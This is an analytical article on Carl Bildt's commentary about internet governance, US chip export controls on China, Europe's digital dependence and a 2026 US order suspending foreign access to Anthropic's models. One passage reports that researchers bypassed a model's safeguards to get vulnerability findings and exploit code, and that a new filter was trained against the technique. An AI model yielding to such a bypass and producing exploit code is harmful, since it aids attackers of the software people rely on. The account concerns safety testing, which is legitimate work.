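# Carl Bildt on US–China technology and AI competition

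## Who Carl Bildt is, and his case for one internet and a faster Europe, 2014–2021

Carl Bildt is a Swedish politician and diplomat. He was prime minister from 1991 to 1994, when his government negotiated Sweden's entry into the European Union, and foreign minister from 2006 to 2014. Since leaving office he has often written and spoken about technology, especially the rivalry between the United States and China and what it means for Europe. The two powers compete in semiconductors, telecoms equipment, software and artificial intelligence (AI). The Berlin research institute SWP (2019) pointed out that Europe relied on China for hardware and on the United States for software and security.

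Between 2014 and 2021, Bildt argued that the internet should stay a single global network, and that Europe was losing a race in digital technology and had to speed up. Keeping a single network requires the cooperation of China, which is also a competitor in that race. Over these years, his emphasis moved from the network to the race.

### Offices and interests

According to the profile *Carl Bildt* on Inside Global Tech, the technology blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, Bildt advises the firm's clients on public policy, though he is not a lawyer. He was the first non-American on the board of trustees of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He also advised ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, and co-wrote a study with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on building a transatlantic digital marketplace. He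 co-chaired the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) and wrote columns for Project Syndicate and the Washington Post.

Some of these ties could influence his views. Companies hire firms like Covington for help with regulation, and Bildt has long opposed European rules that make it harder to move data abroad. ICANN, RAND and the Atlantic Council all have some stake in the American-led digital order that he tends to defend. None of this shows that anyone paid for his opinions, and he already supported open markets as prime minister, when he liberalised Sweden's economy. Still, his arguments deserve extra scrutiny where their conclusions suit American technology companies.

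### How an internet without an owner could splinter

The internet is a network of networks, most of them privately owned, and no one runs the whole. Operators exchange traffic because it benefits them, and their networks need only a few things in common. ICANN coordinates the names and numbers, the Internet Engineering Task Force writes most of the core protocols that let different machines exchange data, and the World Wide Web Consortium sets standards for the web. Engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments can all take part in this work, under a multi-stakeholder model that is meant to stop any one of them from taking control. Some governments would rather give more of the work to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which only states vote.

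Because the arrangement is voluntary, the global network can break into national or bloc networks with different rules, equipment and services. This is a splintered internet, and the political scientist Nye (2016) used the word "splinternet" for it. The break can be partial. A government can block foreign websites while its cables and addresses stay compatible with everyone else's, or it can make companies store data inside the country ("data localisation"). Countries could also adopt incompatible protocols, which would split the network itself. Censorship and data localisation were already common in the mid-2010s, while a deliberate split in the protocols was mostly a fear.

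### The commission and *One Internet*

In January 2014 two think tanks, Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation and Britain's Chatham House, set up a commission to respond to these trends and made Bildt its chair. Its 29 members included Nye and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and its research network produced more than 50 papers. One member came from Hong Kong, but none came from mainland China or Russia, the two states Bildt named as the main challengers to the open model.

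The commission published its conclusions in June 2016, in the Global Commission on Internet Governance's *One Internet* (2016). At the launch, as Intermedia (2016) reported, Bildt called the risk that the internet would break apart "real". The commissioners sketched three futures:

- In the worst, crime, surveillance and national restrictions become so costly that people stop using the network. The commissioners put the cost of cybercrime at up to $445 billion in 2016 and thought it could reach $3 trillion a year by 2020.
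- In the middle one, the world muddles along. Governments resort to trade barriers, censorship and data localisation, and more than three billion people stay offline. Splintering could take more than one per cent a year off a country's GDP, more than four per cent off domestic investment and almost two per cent off exports.
- In the best, the network stays open and billions more people join it. Connected devices alone could add up to $11.1 trillion to the world economy by 2025.

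The commissioners expected a slow loss more than a sudden break, and they attached their estimate of GDP losses from splintering to the muddled scenario rather than the catastrophic one. The figures need some caution, because the commissioners wrote that they had drawn the scenarios starkly for emphasis, and because the losses match their estimate for restrictions on data flows, a narrower problem than a network breaking up. They blamed companies for building closed platforms that limited the internet's earlier openness, and some governments for putting up borders in cyberspace in pursuit of what they called a "misguided" idea of sovereignty.

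The commissioners' main proposal was a "social compact" among governments, companies, engineers and citizens. States would keep people safe online within clear legal limits, and companies would be accountable for the data they hold. The commissioners also urged UN members to agree not to attack the internet's core infrastructure. They told governments not to demand back doors into encrypted systems, and wanted manufacturers to accept legal liability for the quality of their products. They pressed network operators to adopt IPv6, the newer address system, because the old one had run out of addresses. They defended the multi-stakeholder governance bodies, but admitted that these could look like an exclusive club and had to become easier to join.

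The compact's weak point was enforcement, because the commissioners chose norms over binding rules. It would work only if governments that wanted control over their networks gave some of it up, and they mostly did not. In *Securing the digital transition* (2018), a column the Gulf Times carried, Bildt wrote that progress since 2016 had been limited and that UN efforts to set rules had reached an impasse. He expected governments to fall back on quick national measures, such as data localisation and content restrictions, and warned of a legal "arms race" that would bring new borders.

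### China enters the argument

Speaking for himself, Bildt was blunter about China than the commission was. In remarks of June 2015, which ECFR published as *The future global order*, he said that China and Russia wanted to control information flows to keep their regimes secure, and had made an agreement with each other on "information security". The US government was then preparing to stop overseeing the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which keeps the central records of internet addresses. Bildt thought the handover would matter little in practice, because the US had never used its power, but would be very important as a symbol, because many people saw the oversight as proof that America controlled the internet. If the handover failed, he said, China and Russia might try to impose their own version of order. It went through in October 2016, about a year later than he had expected.

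In October 2015 Bildt made his case directly to Beijing in a column titled *One net, one future*, which also appeared as the World Economic Forum's *What is the future of cyber governance?* (2015). He compared US–Chinese talks on cyberattacks to Cold War nuclear summits. China was promoting "One Belt, One Road", its plan to link its economy with Central Asia and Europe, and Bildt replied that China's future depended just as much on "One Net". He also wanted the United States to accept that it was no longer the only cyberpower. He directed much of his criticism at Europe, where he saw the demand to keep data on European soil as "digital protectionism".

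Bildt argued that data security depends on secure systems and encryption, not on where the data is stored. Attackers based in China had recently stolen up to 22 million files from the US government's personnel office, and keeping those files at home had not protected them. His argument is right about theft, but it is a weaker answer to the concern behind the ruling he was criticising. The EU's Court of Justice had just struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that let companies send Europeans' data to America, because the judges were concerned about the access American authorities had under American law. Jurisdiction matters when a government can order a company to hand over data, and encryption then helps only if the customer holds the key. The following year, the Global Commission on Internet Governance was more even-handed. Its members accepted that governments had good reasons to keep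 sensitive state data at home, and noted that states could reduce the demand for data localisation by respecting the privacy of foreigners.

In March 2018, during Donald Trump's dispute with Europe over steel tariffs, Bildt wrote a Washington Post column that the Miami Herald ran as *China could win the West's stupid — and pointless — war over steel*. He argued that China stood to gain from quarrels between the allies. Control of digital technology would be "the new global race", he wrote, and the West must not lose it. The compact of 2016 was supposed to include everyone, but he now wanted Americans and Europeans to settle questions such as technology controls, data flows and intellectual property between themselves. He doubted that China would agree to the rules of the new order.

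In May 2019 the Trump administration announced that it was putting Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies. Europeans had to decide whether to let Huawei into their new 5G mobile networks. Washington pressed them to refuse, and Beijing threatened retaliation if they did. When GZERO Media asked Bildt in *Carl Bildt on European trade & politics in 2020* (2020) whether Huawei had a future in Europe, he said that Europe's own joint security assessments would be decisive and that one had to be careful about who got into the core infrastructure, but he did not call for a ban.

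### Living with China

Bildt (2020) set out that position more fully in *How Europe Can Live with China*, published that June. Trump was attacking China ahead of the November election, but Bildt expected the confrontation to escalate even if Joe Biden won, because politicians in both parties wanted to curb China's rise. He doubted that anyone could, because Chinese income per head, adjusted for local prices, was only about a third of the American level, which left much room for growth. If China closed even half of its gap with Taiwan, he wrote, its economy would be twice the size of America's or the EU's.

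The projection is plausible, since China has more than four times as many people as the United States and needs only about half of America's income per head to have twice its output. But by the same calculation, China already had the larger economy with a third of American income per head, while Bildt wrote that it was still catching up. China was still behind only at market exchange rates, so he was mixing two measures. The difference matters somewhat for a technology race, because market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, including chips. Bildt also listed what might slow China down: an ageing population, debt, a loss-making state sector and a political system "woefully unsuited" to a modern society.

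On this argument, China would become more important whatever the US did, and Europe "can no longer count on the US as a reliable, likeminded partner". Europe therefore needed its own China policy, which would balance engagement with competition. Engagement was for problems that Europe could not solve without China, which produced nearly 30 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases and shared Europe's interest in public health and in reforming the World Trade Organization. Competition meant screening Chinese investment in sensitive sectors, securing fair terms for European firms against state-subsidised Chinese companies, and holding China to its commitments. Bildt warned that if Beijing used violence to suppress Hong Kong, the EU would have to toughen its policy considerably.

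This was close to the official view in Brussels. *The Sinatra Doctrine*, an article from the EU's foreign service, likewise argued that Europe should use its single market to defend its interests while still working with Beijing on pandemics and climate change. The article also called for a united front among member states, and Bildt was too hopeful about that. He thought that as public opinion hardened, it would become much more difficult for countries like Hungary to block EU action on human rights in China, but Hungary blocked an EU statement on Hong Kong the following spring.

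Sweden's decision in autumn 2020 to ban Chinese vendors from its 5G networks showed how hard the balance is to strike. According to *Ericsson CEO criticises Swedish Huawei ban* (2020), Börje Ekholm, the CEO of Huawei's Swedish competitor Ericsson, objected to the ban. He preferred the EU's common "toolbox", which advises governments to reduce the risks in their networks without banning suppliers outright. Both the ban and the objection fit Bildt's formula, because he had said what Europe should weigh but not how to tell when competition should take priority in a case like this.

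### A digital emergency

Three months after the China column, Bildt turned to Europe's own weakness. In *Europe's Digital Emergency*, a column of 23 September 2020, Bildt (2020) declared that the EU was falling behind China and America "rapidly and inexcusably". He backed this up with a run of figures, which also appeared in a reprint, *This is how Europe can revitalize its digital innovation* (2020):

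- On mobile networks, a study by the European Round Table for Industry, an association of company leaders, put the EU three years behind the United States in introducing 4G, and nearly as far behind China. The lag in 5G base stations was greater still.
- On AI, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had compared the three in 2019. The United States led in talent, research, development and hardware, and China led in adoption and data. The EU led in nothing, though it came close to the Americans on talent.
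- Of the ten largest start-ups worth $1 billion or more, one index counted six from the United States, three from China and one from Singapore.
- The American technology giants were together worth more than all the listed companies in Europe.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Valuations swing with the market, and a table of the leaders in each category doesn't show how far behind the others are. The 4G figure measures how late Europeans installed the equipment, not whether they could make it. Bildt blurred this distinction when he wrote that Europe's technological contributions to the move to 5G were "notably absent", then mentioned in the same paragraph that Ericsson and Nokia are European. In 2015 he had boasted that European technology drove the mobile internet and that about half of the world's mobile traffic went through European infrastructure. He had also told Europeans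 not to fear the American giants, since nothing guaranteed that they would still lead in ten years. Halfway through that period those companies had pulled further ahead, so his later alarm was the better judgement on this point.

Bildt thought Europe had talent but was held back by fragmented, old-fashioned governance that slowed the building of 5G, too little money for basic research, and shallow capital markets that left promising start-ups for rich American companies to buy. These criticisms imply simpler common rules, more research funding and a proper European capital market, but he attached no sums, laws or deadlines to these remedies. His one explicit demand was that Europe declare a "digital emergency", as the European Parliament had declared a climate emergency the year before. He also saw no use in complaining about Chinese state support, because he expected the companies that give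 customers what they want to succeed. In June, however, he had asked for stronger mechanisms against such support.

### Sovereignty or partnership

In 2021, Bildt spoke about the emergency to the Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), a think tank in Dublin. The IIEA's summary of the talk, *A Transatlantic Partnership for Europe's Digital Future?*, describes a choice that Europe may face. It could work toward digital sovereignty, the ability to run its digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers or governments, perhaps harming its relations with important partners. Or it could seek a transatlantic partnership, in which Europe and the United States develop and regulate technology together.

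Google supported the event series that included the talk, and it sells much of what a digitally sovereign Europe would want to replace. The programme was not one-sided, though. The IIEA's project page, *Europe's Digital Future*, shows that the institute also invited Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, to present the Commission's plans for digital sovereignty.

European leaders who wanted sovereignty mostly denied that there was a choice to make. Michel (2021) made the case as president of the European Council in *Digital sovereignty is central to European strategic autonomy*. A policy brief from CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, stated that sovereignty "does not mean autarky" and that Europe and America were converging. Vestager and Borrell (2021), two of the Commission's most senior members, promised that Europe would pursue its "digital decade" in close partnership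 with its allies. Politicians often avoid admitting trade-offs, so these statements prove little by themselves, but a sceptic of sovereignty reached a similar conclusion. In the IIEA's *European Digital Sovereignty and the Transatlantic Relationship*, Fredrik Erixon argued that replacing foreign suppliers with local ones was unrealistic, but he still wanted Europe to build its own capacity to use and commercialise new technology and to work more closely with the United States.

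Bildt's own remedies include deeper capital markets, better-funded research and faster 5G, which would make Europe both less dependent and a more useful partner to the United States. Common rules with Washington need not conflict with either aim, as long as each side accepts some differences over privacy. The two aims do conflict if governments reserve their cloud contracts for European companies, because American companies lose the business and Washington will object. They also conflict when Europeans want to keep data out of reach of American law. A strict form of sovereignty, which Erixon thought unrealistic, would therefore force Europe to choose between the two aims. The looser form that Michel's colleagues were describing would do so much less.

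That April, *Europe's Capacity to Act in the Global Tech Race* (Sahin and Barker, 2021) described another danger, that two technology blocs could force other countries to side with either the United States or China. Bildt saw China as a rival and the United States as an ally, so the choice would not have been hard for him. But a partnership with the United States would not reduce Europe's dependence on it. In June 2020 Bildt had written that Europe could no longer rely on the United States, and within about a year he was presenting a deeper partnership with it as the alternative to sovereignty. Biden had replaced Trump in between, which may explain the warmer tone. It also means that the case for partnership depended on who was president, which Europeans do not decide. Bildt would have to face that dependence again in 2026.

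## The chip war and a joint answer from Europe and America, 2022–2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two rules restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone in China. Earlier restrictions had targeted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. About two weeks after the new rules came out, Bildt wrote that a full-scale economic war over technology had begun.

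### What the October rules restricted

Export controls are government rules that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods, software or services to foreign buyers. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS announced that sellers would need a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, computers containing them, or items for a supercomputer, and to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres, where a smaller number roughly means denser and faster circuits. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge those for factories owned by multinationals case by case. Americans also needed permission to help such factories develop or make chips.

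The rules also covered some goods made outside the United States, if they were advanced computing items or were bound for a Chinese supercomputer or one of 28 listed Chinese organisations. Washington could do this because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), told its clients the result was an "effective embargo".

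### "The Great Chips War"

Bildt responded in *The Great Chips War*, a column for Project Syndicate that Diplomatic Courier reprinted on 23 October 2022. He began with the semiconductor value chain, writing that the United States and its closest allies held every key step, from chip design through manufacturing equipment to fabrication. American companies dominated design, Europe supplied indispensable equipment, and factories in East Asia, mainly in Taiwan but also in South Korea, made all of the most advanced chips.

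This is broadly right. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*. But Bildt left out the American and Japanese equipment makers. Much of Washington's power over foreign factories came from their reliance on American machines, and the export controls would have had large gaps if Japan and the Netherlands had not added their own in 2023.

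His precedent was Huawei. Two years earlier, he wrote, the US had banned all sales of advanced chips to the company, which lost 80 per cent of its share of the world smartphone market and then had to sell its smartphone unit, Honor. Now Washington wanted to do the same to all of China. Several details here are off. Honor was Huawei's cheaper brand, not its whole phone business, and Huawei kept making phones under its own name. The order of events is also wrong. Huawei sold Honor in November 2020, and much of the fall in its market share, from about a fifth in mid-2020 to about 4 per cent in early 2021, came afterwards, partly because Honor's phones no longer counted. Nor was the ban total, since Washington let Qualcomm sell Huawei chips for 4G phones until 2024. (Bildt also had President Biden signing the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, in late August 2022. Biden signed it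 on 9 August.)

The comparison still holds despite these slips, because the sanctions badly damaged Huawei. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. But by 2024 it was back at 862 billion, so the precedent also includes a recovery that Bildt had not foreseen.

Bildt wrote that the official aim was to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military, but that the rules would in effect hold China back in the industries that decide national power. BIS did cite military uses, along with surveillance and human rights abuses, as reasons for the rules. But American officials were more open about the wider purpose than Bildt suggested. At a briefing six days after the announcement, BIS linked the controls to a goal set by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies (Arnold & Porter, 2022).

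He also overstated the burden on Europe. He wrote that a European company exporting to China now had to be doubly sure that its products contained no chips with an American connection. That was true if the company sold supercomputer parts or supplied one of the 28 listed organisations. A maker of lifts or dishwashers with ordinary chips faced much less risk, though it might still need legal advice to confirm this.

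### Damage and self-sufficiency

Bildt expected the controls to severely damage China's high-tech sector and, over time, many other parts of its economy, but the wider damage did not occur. According to China's statistics bureau, the country made 324 billion integrated circuits in 2022 and 451 billion in 2024. Most were ordinary chips for cars, appliances and machines, so the totals are a poor guide to AI, but they are hard to reconcile with damage across the economy. Even in AI, Bildt wrote in July 2026, the American lead amounted to months and seemed to have shrunk.

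His forecast about self-sufficiency has held up better. He wrote that China would invest heavily in its own chips but that this would take time to produce results, especially since the controls also withheld the equipment it needed. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The chip embarrassed Washington because it was well beyond the limit BIS had set a year earlier. But TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, which put China about five years behind.

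Quantity has been at least as big a problem. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when the American company Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, so his figure may be low. Chinese companies' purchases are better evidence. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 they paid Nvidia $2.4 billion for licensed Hopper chips, a 2022 design, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). They would have had little reason to buy them if China could make enough chips that were as good.

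### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented chips

Bildt wrote in 2022 that China was probably already stockpiling chips and was working on "sophisticated new networks to circumvent the sanctions". This was his most accurate forecast, although some of the ways around the controls did not involve smuggling.

A Chinese company could try to buy chips through a subsidiary abroad, but BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from Biden's last days in office that limited chip sales to most of the world. That left some doubt about which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) described the resulting question of whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence.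 On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

Renting chips abroad was simpler still, because engineers in China can train a model on chips in Singapore without moving any hardware across a border. Controls on shipping chips did little to stop them. BIS tried to close this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.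 Unless the customer belongs to an American company, exporters also need a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

Smuggling itself became a political fight in Washington that autumn. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with his company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had never acknowledged this before.

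The dispute is now about what Nvidia knew, and much of it concerns Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (CyberScoop, 2026) cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and said some of the chips may have gone to China. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect a former Megaspeed executive, with whom Huang had a relationship, of ties to Chinese intelligence. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving her any confidential information. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not suspected Megaspeed.

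This denial is about belief, and it leaves open whether Nvidia should have known. The *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. A Justice Department official has said that the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The senators are still investigating, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that they had authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

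### How far the two sectors have separated

Bildt thought the controls removed any remaining doubt that America and China were decoupling, or separating economies that had depended on each other. Decoupling in overall trade has been slower than he suggested. The two countries traded a record $690 billion of goods in 2022, the year of his column, and $582 billion in 2024. The tariffs of 2025 then caused a much steeper fall.

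The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful Hopper chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Covington, the law firm whose clients Bildt advises, describes the arrangement in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS put the policy into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now judges such licences case by case instead of normally refusing them. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their own chips, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Sales of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United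 States. BIS still normally refuses licences for more powerful chips.

Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 exports to China, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By late August 2026 Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China, though it forecast no data-centre revenue there, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. It then sold $2.4 billion worth. On 17 November Colette Kress, who briefly ran the company between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement by the board, said that the shipments had stopped. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume, Reuters reported. At the start of December 2026 an American company could get permission to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia was not shipping any.

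Beijing has pushed for separation too. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, though the companies wanted more. Each government wants to depend less on the other, but their companies keep trading where they can. Bildt was right about the direction, but in 2022 he treated the separation as settled, and three years later an American president partly reversed it in return for a share of the revenue.

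### Bildt's verdict of 2026, and the case for the controls

Bildt returned to the question in *Allra mest om AI och dess olika konsekvenser*, a post on his Swedish blog dated 12 July 2026. He wrote that the American restrictions, chiefly on semiconductors, partly slow China down but also lead it to invest heavily in its own technology to depend less on America's (paraphrased from the Swedish). He did not say which effect was larger or whether he would keep the controls.

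Bildt himself had qualified the second half of this verdict in 2022, when he noted that China had "invested massively" in its own chips before the controls arrived. Beijing's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, dates from 2015. The restrictions gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which matters a good deal to a young industry. But they did not create the drive for self-sufficiency, and lifting them would probably not end it.

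Defenders of the controls can also point out that the 2022 rules covered equipment as well as chips. A ban on chips alone would give Chinese manufacturers a protected market, but a ban on equipment makes it harder for them to supply that market. Bildt made this point in his column but not in his blog post four years later.

In its November rule, BIS justified the controls on security grounds, arguing that anyone with enough advanced chips can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. On this view, the controls only need to keep the most capable systems from China's army and spy agencies for a while, or limit how many copies those agencies can run. A lead of a few months may then justify large sacrifices, especially if it would have been smaller without the controls. No one can observe what would have happened without them, so both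 sides can cite the same narrow gap as evidence. But the smuggling, the rented data centres and the billions spent on older chips all suggest that Chinese companies are short of computing power.

Huang argues nearly the opposite. He told the senators that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, which is an argument for selling abroad as widely as the law allows. This argument clearly serves Nvidia's interests, but it also addresses the problem Bildt raised, because a Chinese developer who can buy American chips has less reason to help Huawei improve its own.

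On the evidence so far, the controls have given the United States some time in advanced computing, but they have also made China more determined to develop its own chip industry. They look more defensible as a way to delay specific military uses than as a way to hold back the Chinese economy, the effect Bildt stressed in 2022.

### The work with Anja Manuel

If the allies hold the key steps of the value chain, they can control them properly only by acting together. Bildt worked on this as co-chair of an initiative on technology and trade at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. His co-chair was Anja Manuel, who directs the Aspen Strategy Group, an American foreign-policy forum, and is a partner in a consulting firm. The project developed the idea of partnership, which he had favored over digital sovereignty in 2021.

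CEPA published Bildt and Manuel's article in February 2025, in the week of the Paris AI summit and shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with a cheap and capable model. They wanted Europe to loosen rules that held back new technology. They argued that Washington could not impose its rules on the rest of the world and should quickly drop its limits on selling the most powerful chips to allies such as Poland and Estonia. They proposed common AI standards, limited to preventing harm to national security. They also suggested that the two sides agree on encryption that quantum computers could not break, before those computers come into wide use, and keep personal data flowing across the Atlantic.

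The limits on Poland and Estonia came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and then formally rescinded in November 2026. This was the outcome Bildt and Manuel had asked for, though nothing suggests their article was the reason.

As proof that the allies could work together, they recalled how quickly Washington and Brussels had coordinated trade controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Coordinating on China is much harder. Russia had started a war on the EU's border, while China is a major market for European manufacturers, including makers of chip equipment, and a common policy would cost some member states far more than others.

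Later that year, CEPA published "Tech 2030", a fuller plan for cooperation between Europe and the United States. "Tech 2030" recommended that Europe adopt a single list of technologies subject to export controls, because under present rules Brussels can only advise national governments, and the results are slow and uneven. It urged the US to restore trust that it would not use a "kill switch" to cut Europe off from advanced technology. The paper also called for a semiconductor pact that would combine American design with European manufacturing equipment and include Britain, the home of the chip designer Arm, and for cooperation on undersea cables, 6G networks, space and critical minerals.

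The proposals on chips would require more of Europe than of America. European governments would give up some control over their own exports, and their companies would probably lose sales in China. In return they would get an American assurance, which a later administration could withdraw. The pact also has no rule for what happens when Washington changes its policy. If Europe had tightened its controls in 2025 to match the American ones, its companies would have seen Nvidia get permission a few months later to sell H200s to China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US Treasury. The pact would have been fairer if it had required both sides to consult each other before loosening controls as well as before tightening them.

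How far "Tech 2030" represents Bildt's own views is uncertain. CEPA presents it as the product of an initiative led by members of its advisory council and thanks him, as co-chair, for advice and strategic guidance, but says the content does not necessarily reflect any individual member's views. He therefore shares responsibility for the project, but its individual recommendations cannot safely be attributed to him. CEPA names no funder in the acknowledgements, but it thanks Molly Montgomery, a CEPA board member and a director of public policy at Meta. Some of the advice would suit Meta, such as the warning that massive EU fines on American technology companies would "go down badly" in Washington, though that does not make it wrong.

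By the following spring Bildt's tone toward the United States had changed. In *Europe's Economic Emergency* (2026), a Project Syndicate column of 23 April, he wrote that Trump's threat to seize Greenland and his anger at Europe's refusal to join the war against Iran cast "serious doubts" on whether America would defend Europe at all. He did not mention chips or China. He called on the EU to complete its single market, including in digital connectivity and investment capital, because without a strong industrial and technological base it could have neither security nor "strategic autonomy". Within three months, American limits on Anthropic's AI models gave Europeans a concrete example of the kill switch that "Tech 2030" had asked Washington to rule out.

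## American limits on AI models, Chinese open models and Europe's dependence, 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from its two newest models. Until then Washington had mainly used its technology controls to keep chips and machines out of China.

### The Fable order

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, three days earlier. Fable was for the general public and had filters to block requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them find weaknesses in software before attackers did. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* (2026), Anthropic did not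 open Glasswing to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, until 2 June.

Anthropic set out the terms the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time and took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

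The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could do them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese model.

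The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported. Access to Mythos returned more slowly. The government approved it for some American organisations on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its other partners, at home and abroad.

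### What Bildt took from it

In *Om toppmöten med både G7 och EU*, a blog post of 14 June, Bildt (2026) called the order a cold shower. He wrote that the details were interesting, but that the political signal to the rest of the world mattered more: "we cannot rely on having access to these advanced American AI models" (translated from the Swedish). He expected many users to rely more on Chinese models that performed nearly as well. He also expected Europeans to call for their own models, but thought building them would be much harder than calling for them.

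Bildt wrote about the order again on 12 July, saying it showed that the American administration could restrict the use of advanced models without notice. He said it had given China a first-class sales argument around the world and Europe a "brutal warning" (translated) about where its dependence could lead.

Bildt was right about the main point. The order came without notice and applied equally to a Swedish bank and a Chinese army unit. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the dispute went beyond one company. But when he wrote in July, Bildt did not mention that the government had lifted the Fable controls twelve days earlier.

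Bildt also wrote that the administration had earlier banned the spread of the first Mythos model for a time. But according to *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, Anthropic itself decided in April to give Mythos only to selected organisations because of what the model could do. The difference matters for Bildt's argument because any developer, including a European one, might hold back a dangerous model, while only a foreign government can shut Europeans out because they are European.

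The order also shows a gap in Bildt's 2015 case against keeping data in Europe, because encryption does not help a customer whose supplier must obey another country's order to stop the service. Supporters of European suppliers had worried about this risk for years.

### Closed and open models

Most leading American models are closed. Customers send their requests to the developer's servers and pay for the answers, so the developer, or its government, can cut them off. The best-known Chinese developers publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt them. Bildt calls these models "open source", but the usual term is "open-weight" because the developers rarely publish the training data.

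In his July post, Bildt wrote that the American companies took their approach because they had to charge for their models to pay for developing them. He said the Chinese models were perhaps a few months behind but far cheaper, and customers could run them on their own systems. He thought they would obviously be more attractive in much of the world.

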